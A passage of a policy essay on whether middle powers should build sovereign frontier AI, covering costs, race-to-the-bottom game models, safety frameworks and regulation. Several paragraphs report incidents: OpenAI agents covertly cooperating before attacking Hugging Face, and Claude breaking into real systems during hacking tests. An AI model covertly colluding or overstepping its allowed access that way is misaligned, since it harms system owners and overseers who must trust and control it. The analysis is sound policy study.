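The final training run is only part of the cost. Leicht argues that the low figures often cited for Chinese models leave out experiments, later stages of training and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. But Kan and colleagues include experiments in their estimate for Motif 3, and it is still only about $15 million in compute.

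### Leicht's $500 billion

Under Leicht's plan, an allied frontier project would spend most of its money on hardware and almost a third on staff and political support.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Three million chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
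| Rented compute and repurposed public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

For the hardware estimate, Leicht assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one major American laboratory has already scheduled. The project would have fewer customers to serve but more research to catch up on. Leicht adds a premium for inexperience in building data centres and admits that the numbers could be far off. The rented compute would let researchers start work before the new data centres open.

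The project would have to hire most of its researchers from American laboratories, partly for the unpublished techniques they would bring. Leicht budgets $2.5 billion for about seven founders. About 3,000 technical staff would cost another $40 billion, because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. A further $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up. Leicht also budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each. Those salaries would come to only $3–5 billion over four years, but the error makes little difference to the total.

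The $80 billion, which is more unusual, would pay for cheaper electricity for industry, compensation for people who lose out from AI and payments to regions that host data centres. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes" and fears that without it, voters would turn against the project before it produced anything. Some governments have considered similar spending anyway.

If all went well, the project might release a frontier model within about two years of its launch. It would then need further subsidies to turn the model into a business, and possibly rules that push companies in member countries to use it. At every stage it would depend on Washington allowing Nvidia to sell it chips. Leicht proposes securing that permission by threatening to withhold the supplies that American chipmaking needs.

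South Korea's data-centre plan casts doubt on Leicht's claim that no single country could pay for a sovereign frontier project. Korea wants more capacity by 2029 than the five to six gigawatts in Leicht's budget. Korean companies can plan on this scale partly because they expect American laboratories to rent the space, whereas a sovereign frontier project would have to fill its data centres with its own work and wait years for revenue. Korea could repurpose some of the capacity in an emergency, but it would still lack the researchers for a frontier project.

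### Would a fast-follower help in a cut-off?

Leicht accepts that fast-followers can be useful, because they give American companies some competition and let a government train a model on secret data without sharing that data. Leicht would encourage them where ordinary economic policy can do so, but does not think they solve the problem that drives countries to build them.

The argument has two cases. If the US government restricted the best models to itself and a few favoured buyers, followers could no longer distil those models or even find out what they can do. American labs would also have much better AI agents to speed up their research, so the gap would grow just as allies most needed to close it. If the US government does not restrict access, allies can import better models than they could build, and put the money they would have spent on building towards using them.

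This argument is persuasive about a permanent lockdown, but it leaves out temporary and partial ones, such as the nineteen days without Fable. A ministry that could switch to a model a year behind the frontier would have kept working, though with some loss of quality. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht acknowledges this and suggests that European allies could jointly keep a developer like Mistral as a fallback. The cost to each country would then be small.

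A government could get the same protection more cheaply by keeping a copy of somebody else's open-weight model, but it would then rely on other developers to keep publishing good ones. Kan and colleagues note that licences are already becoming more restrictive. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate with Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, before offering that model to customers. If Chinese companies stopped publishing in 2027, a country without its own developers would still have its 2027 model in 2030, while a fast-follower could keep improving its own.

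Motif 3 is the best evidence that this protection is affordable. Its compute cost $15 million, about 0.003 percent of Leicht's budget, and in August it outscored the leading American open-weight models. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major state could afford to do the same. That may be too optimistic. They acknowledge that the developers could have tuned Motif 3 to the benchmarks, and the experts and users in the Korean contest preferred its rivals. But even if a comparable model cost ten times as much, dozens of governments could afford it.

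Leicht's other objection is political. A government that has put a few hundred million dollars into a national champion doesn't want to admit failure, so it waits another year and meanwhile may push its own offices and companies to use an inferior product. The Korean tournament is a sensible defence against this, since a team that falls behind loses its funding within months. But the tournament also eliminated the team with the best benchmark results, Motif, and Kan and colleagues think it may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

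## Does one more developer make a disaster more likely?

If dozens of governments can afford a model like Motif 3, the world could soon have many more AI developers. Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study races to build a dangerous technology, and they mostly find that more rivals make a disaster more likely. But they usually assume that a new rival is as likely to win as the others, which isn't true of any sovereign program today.

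### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

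Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by dropping all its precautions, but when μ is 5, dropping them closes only a fifth of the gap.

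In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All the teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

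The number of teams matters because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to about 33 percent with three teams and 60 percent with five.

### When another team makes the race safer

A real developer knows something about its own ability. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take more risk than strong ones. With n teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. A reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, and each extra team makes that less likely. But an extra team also makes every weak team more reckless, so whether the risk rises or falls depends on μ. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3.0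 to 1.3 percent. With μ = 1, it raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it only has to keep the runner-up from wanting to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gives up if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

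For example, if e is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. A third team with a capability of 0.1 would not change the risk, because it has even less reason than the runner-up to try to win. A third team with a capability of 0.8 would become the runner-up and double the risk to 80 percent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

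| What the teams know | μ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

In this model, when every team's capability is public, the risk rises with the number of teams because capabilities are drawn at random, and more teams make it more likely that the top two are close together. A team far behind the leaders adds no pressure. But a sovereign program's capability isn't drawn at random. Mistral's models are well behind the best closed models, and anyone who follows the benchmarks knows it, so adding Mistral to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't change the modeled risk.

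### Accidents by developers who lose

That reassuring result assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues state in a footnote. The assumption makes sense if the first powerful AI determines what happens afterward, but it makes less sense for biological misuse or an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, because a model a year behind the frontier might be capable enough for either.

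If each developer can cause a disaster independently, the total risk is 1 minus the product of every developer's (1 − p), where p is that developer's own risk. For example, if three developers each have an illustrative 5 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. A fourth developer with the same 5 percent risk raises the total to 18.5 percent. If the fourth developer's risk is 1 percent instead, the total is 15.1 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the total is 31.4 percent. An extra developer always adds some risk, but how much depends mainly on how careful and capable it is.

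The risks from different AI developers are probably not independent. Developers train similar systems in similar ways, so one flaw could affect all of them, and the fourth developer would then add less risk than the formula suggests. A follower also benefits from arriving late, because by the time it reaches a given capability, others have used models of that strength for months and found some of the dangers. The follower still has to act on what they found.

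The formula also leaves out any effect a newcomer has on the other developers' behaviour. If a newcomer with a 1 percent risk made the three leaders slightly more careful, so that each one's risk fell from 5 percent to below 4.7 percent, the total risk would be lower than before the newcomer arrived. The newcomer could instead make them less careful.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two competing states and finds that both take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions count towards the overall risk as well as the winner's, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two states' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level up to 45 percent lower than it would if only the winner's precautions counted. With an enmity of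 0.2, which may be closer to the relationship between allies, the same formula gives a reduction of at most 10 percent.

But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in this sense can be high even without hostility, because losing would badly damage a state's security, whoever wins. A government that expects American dominance in AI to make its country a vassal could score high on enmity while remaining a loyal member of NATO.

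### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the rule that the highest score always wins. They include luck and a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves a state's chances of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because neglecting safety is more likely to bring victory.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind competes less, while two states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so it is usually safer for capabilities to be public.

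Their example of the danger of private information is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. American officials already feared they were behind and responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

AI developers exaggerate too, as K2 Horizon's developers did. But that model's weights are public, so American officials can test it instead of guessing as they did in 1957. A secret military program would be harder to judge, so a leader might race against a rival that did not exist.

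In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state that is behind would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that if the state is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it doesn't take the risk unless it catches up. Most middle powers are both weak in AI and friendly to at least one of the leaders, so this is some evidence against the fear that they will gamble out of desperation. But it assumes that they understand their position, and a government that has promised voters a national champion may not want to admit that it is behind.

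In all these models, each side chooses its precautions or decides whether to use a technology, but we can learn little from them about rivals who can watch each other and keep adjusting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

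Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective hazard. A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its rival's. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh focus on keeps both at a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is not an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival did not. Between these cutoffs either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

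In the cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. The follower's racing does no harm in this model because the danger depends only on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research. But the leader must be willing to give up its lead, and it keeps racing if safety research is too far behind.

Cooperation also depends on what the firms can see. If they use new AI models internally for months before releasing them, one firm can build up a lead before the other notices. In the range where either outcome is possible, too long a delay can make cooperation break down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who can report on unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to what they see later. AI companies release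 new models every few months and can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion seems more relevant to a long race. Armstrong and colleagues' model may be the better guide to the final weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

### Dividing up chips and researchers

A new developer also needs chips and staff, which it may take from existing developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

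They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well compete and hope to win.

A coalition that bought three million Nvidia chips and hired thousands of people from American laboratories would fit this model fairly well, because it would compete with the leaders for scarce resources. Korea's $15 million AI model would hardly affect the leaders' supply. A government would fit less well if it brought new resources, for example by paying for power stations that nobody would otherwise have built.

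Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but can also make it safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety. By the same logic, a coalition that kept chips from a small group of leading developers would slow them down but could also make them less careful.

The same model contains the best theoretical case for a sovereign program. In it, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can lower overall risk, partly because private firms respond by slowing down. The University of Chicago names Switzerland as a country advancing a similar approach, but Switzerland's Apertus is far below the frontier. A leading laboratory has no obvious reason to slow down in response to a project that poses no commercial threat, so a cautious public project would probably have to be expensive to have this effect.

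### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up the most dangerous stage of AI development. This stage, the takeoff period, starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower takeoff gives developers more of it by the time they reach each level of capability. In the paper's model, each laboratory always spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

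| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One research limit for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The limit in the last row would maximize the laboratories' combined profits. A milder limit, delaying the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, would still cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

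These numbers are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories choose to spend 50 percent. The 69 months is therefore a result of the model, while the 18 months is an assumption. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 percent, the common limit reduces it to 3.8 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition makes the three laboratories race as hard as Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these also cover futures without a fast takeoff.

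Gan measures the incentive to race by the cut in danger that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. Under a common limit, the required cut is 0.0025, the monthly discount rate r. For each of N racing laboratories, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner and κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories, this is 0.083, or 33 times as much. The first term is Nr instead of r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term reflects the chance of taking the winner's share from a rival.

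A fourth laboratory raises the figure to 0.106, but this depends on how Gan treats danger. In the main version, four laboratories working at a given speed are together no more dangerous than three, so each is responsible for a quarter of the danger instead of a third and cares less about it. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, Gan's formula gives 0.080 for four laboratories, slightly less than for three. The laboratories no longer race harder, but there are four possible sources of catastrophe, and total risk rises with each added laboratory in all the cases Gan calculates for this version, up to five laboratories.

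Gan is also more pessimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the influence of a single careful developer. If one of the three leaders cut its research to the cooperative level, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction from limiting all three.

Full sharing of findings would work much better. If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Even without any limit, they would then slow to the cooperative pace. Gan admits that real publication falls short because it comes late, is incomplete and reaches foreign rivals.

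The result requires the leaders to share what they know with one another, so it isn't an argument for the open-weight models that middle powers release now. OpenAI and Anthropic still keep their secrets when a follower publishes a weaker model, and they have as much reason to race as before.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that those controls work, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,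 summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it contains no penalties or speed limit and each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The audits could make the race safer by getting companies to work harder on safety, but Gan's model suggests that competition would undo part of the benefit. If every laboratory raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, racing laboratories would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the same increase in safety's share came with a common limit on research.

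Gan's model doesn't cover how well auditors or board committees work, so it can't rule out that the accord will prevent particular accidents. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Binding commitments would be harder to abandon but would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

All six signatories are American, so the accord places no obligations on Mistral or on any government's own program. It also does not require companies to publish their audit results. Other governments therefore learn little from it about unreleased models. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, such knowledge makes mutual restraint easier.

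### A developer a year behind

A middle power far behind the frontier is not the serious contender that most of this work assumes a new competitor to be. Under Gan's formula for the contest, a fourth laboratory level with the other three would have a 25 percent chance of winning the prize, and one a year behind would have about a 12 percent chance. The 12 percent figure is generous for a developer with a tiny fraction of the leaders' compute. Even so, the laggard would barely change a leader's incentive to speed up. Arriving a month earlier would raise the leader's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent by improving its odds of winning, with or without the laggard.

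Most sovereign programs don't seek that prize. A government that wants a fallback for its ministries needs only a model that works when it loses access to American ones, and it gains nothing more by finishing ahead of OpenAI. It therefore has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed than the teams in these race models, though it may neglect safety for other reasons, such as a small budget.

The assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that losers of the race are harmless is also wrong, so a distant follower looks more dangerous than it does in the model. Such a follower adds to the risk mainly because its own AI models could cause an accident or be misused, and the simple formula for independent accidents captures this better than the race models do. A $500 billion coalition close to the frontier would add both that risk and the pressure of another serious rival, unless it merged existing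 competitors into one.

A follower would matter much more if the leaders agreed to slow down. In Gan's example, a common limit stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69, which would give a developer outside the agreement more than four extra years to catch up. Matching a given model would also get cheaper over that time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier AI development, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. The leaders could probably ignore a developer like Mistral at the start of such a slowdown, but they would need its cooperation, or its government's, well before the end.

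## Do sovereign developers take fewer safety precautions?

The danger an extra developer adds depends on how careful it is, and there are good reasons to expect a late starter to be careless. It has less money and fewer safety staff than OpenAI or Anthropic, each month of testing leaves it further behind, and the government that funds it wants results to show voters. If this reasoning is right, sovereign developers probably test their models less and release them sooner than the leading American companies do. There is far more public evidence about testing than about release times, and far more about Mistral than about any other middle-power developer.

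### What developers promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in early 2025, explaining how it would measure its models' risks and what it would do about them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to define the level of risk the company would find intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

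Six of the sixteen came from middle powers: Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and the UAE's technology company G42 and government-run Technology Innovation Institute. Two American and two Chinese companies signed later. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the end of 2025, the list included frameworks from nine of the eleven American signatories, three of the six from middle powers (Cohere, G42 and Naver) and none of the three from China.

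These numbers are small, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle. Cohere published a framework and Mistral did not, even though Cohere's models are much weaker.

The developers also vary in how seriously they treat catastrophic risk in their frameworks. Naver requires a review of its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. G42 sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and hacking. Cohere concentrates on harms to its business customers and questions the research on whether language models make biological weapons easier to build.

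South Korea's LG and India's Sarvam have not published safety frameworks, but they had not promised to, since they did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They may still test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Mistral's failing grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, grades companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. Mistral, the only middle-power company in the index, came last with 0.33, an F.

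The grade covers Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released in December 2025. The institute found no published tests of whether the model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and no commitment to report serious incidents to governments. Mistral still had no safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Anthropic, by comparison, had eleven biology and chemistry experts try to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could attack a simulated corporate network.

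The index relies mainly on public information, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the company may do more safety work than it discloses. But the experts noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down catastrophic risk, which makes a large hidden testing program less likely. The index's evidence ends in early June 2026, four months before Mistral released Large 4.

Mistral's result fits the hypothesis, but xAI's does not. xAI is American and has enormous resources, yet it also got an F, with a score of 0.65. The experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai, did slightly better, with a D-.

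### How often the models refuse dangerous requests

The index also includes tests of how the models behave. HarmBench measures how well a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful content. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses appropriately, using 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, from cyberattacks to defamation. A third test uses virology laboratory questions that experts have judged too dangerous to answer.

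| Model | HarmBench (1 is safest) | AIR-Bench (1 is safest) | Dangerous virology questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 99.5% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.78 | 100% |
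| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 has the worst score on the first two tests and shares the worst score on the third. Being behind the frontier doesn't explain this, because Alibaba's model matches GPT-5.5 on HarmBench and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the best score on AIR-Bench. GLM 5.1 is probably somewhat indiscriminate in what it refuses, since it scored only 0.46 on a test of whether models still answer harmless questions. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.94 on the same test.

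The virology results are less damning for Mistral. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only one question in 200, and because it is a stronger model, its answers are probably more useful to someone with bad intentions. But Google had at least tested for this danger, and concluded that the model's instructions for the critical stages of making a weapon were still too incomplete to give most attackers significant help.

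Euronews (2025) reported in May that, in an earlier test by Enkrypt AI, two Mistral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than rivals to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI sells security products for AI and benefits from alarming results. A ratio like this can also be large when the rivals almost never give such answers. Still, Mistral also did badly in the later tests, which came from researchers with no product to sell.

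### The leading laboratories have accidents too

Most of the serious accidents on record involve models from the leading American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

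Anthropic disclosed three cases that month in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside contractor's mistake had connected it. The company found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It discovered a fourth while gathering material for METR, then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

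These incidents show that extensive testing doesn't guarantee safety and can itself cause accidents. But they are weak evidence that the leading developers are more careless than Mistral. The leaders' models are better at hacking, so the same mistake does more damage, and the leaders also look harder for accidents. A developer can avoid this kind of accident by not running such tests, but then it won't find out what its model would do.

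The leading developers have also weakened their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, so its policy on that point is hardly better than Mistral's.

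### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed safety documents from any AI company. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

METR's reviewers were not convinced by the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their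 review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

In November METR published a second review, after getting much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence could help competitors.

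If the best-documented safety case in the industry depends on the models' limits, a developer with weaker models can make the same case more easily. A model that can't yet escape its developer's control is safe in that respect even if the developer has no safety team. But the argument fails once the model improves enough, and a developer that doesn't test won't know when that happens. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are public because Anthropic let outsiders examine its work. All four companies that took part in METR's pilot study of risks from AI agents, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, were American.

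### Comparing models of equal ability

It is fairer to compare Mistral's safety precautions with those the leading developers took when their models were about as good as Mistral's are now. Mistral's models are weaker than Anthropic's best one, so it would be unfair to expect Mistral to test them as thoroughly.

AI companies appear to have thought safety frameworks were worth having for models less capable than Mistral Large 3. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they began to publish these frameworks in September 2023, when the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which is well behind Mistral Large 3.

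The comparison matters more for Mistral Large 4. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Large 4 came out seventeen months later. If Mistral is eight months to a little over a year behind the frontier, Large 4 is probably at least as capable as Opus 4 overall. It may be worse at biology, since a model's abilities don't all improve together, but only a test could settle that. Such a test is urgent because Mistral published the weights and can't withdraw them.

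Mistral looks more ordinary when compared with other followers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks by June 2026 either, and the experts found little or no testing for dangerous abilities to assess. Many followers therefore seem to neglect such tests, whether or not they come from a middle power. But followers can at least write down what they intend to do about safety, as Cohere, G42 and Naver have done.

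### What the law demands

Voluntary promises matter less where the law requires precautions, and the European Union has the strictest rules of any middle power. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

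Mistral has signed the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Signatories must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on its severity. But the safety chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Schwab and colleagues put Mistral's training runs below 10²⁶ operations, which leaves open whether any of them exceeds 10²⁵. If one does, Mistral must give the Commission a safety framework, and may have done so without publishing it.

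The duties are much lighter below that line. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers of open-source models that don't carry systemic risk are exempt even from the transparency chapter.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Motif 3's $15 million of compute would be only a fraction of that, so the rule almost certainly doesn't cover the model. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

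Elsewhere, most rules apply to the organisations that use a model rather than to its developer. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied target harmful uses nearly four times as often as dangerous capabilities, so regulators usually have to wait until someone does harm. Many of these governments have set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none has the power to act on its findings.

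On paper, American developers face stricter duties than most of their middle-power rivals. California requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A high threshold is reasonable if danger increases with compute. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

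### Will a government regulate its own champion strictly?

France's record suggests that a government might not regulate its own AI developers strictly. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. The final law included binding rules anyway, partly because the European Parliament and other member states also had a say.

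A government that alone controls both the rules and the money has no such check. Britain's nuclear authorities were responsible for the safety of their own reactors at Windscale, where one caught fire in 1957. South Korea's science ministry runs the national AI contest and administers the AI Basic Act, so it would have to enforce any stricter rule against companies whose success it has promised. That doesn't prove it chose a high threshold to spare the contestants, since California uses the same number.

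The AI Act also leaves a gap for military work, since it doesn't apply to systems sold exclusively for defence or national security. Schwab and colleagues found similar exemptions in many other jurisdictions. Mistral already builds military applications and promotes them as a source of European sovereignty. A government that wants its own AI because it fears being cut off in a crisis is likely to want it for defence too, so some of the most sensitive sovereign systems could fall outside civilian rules.

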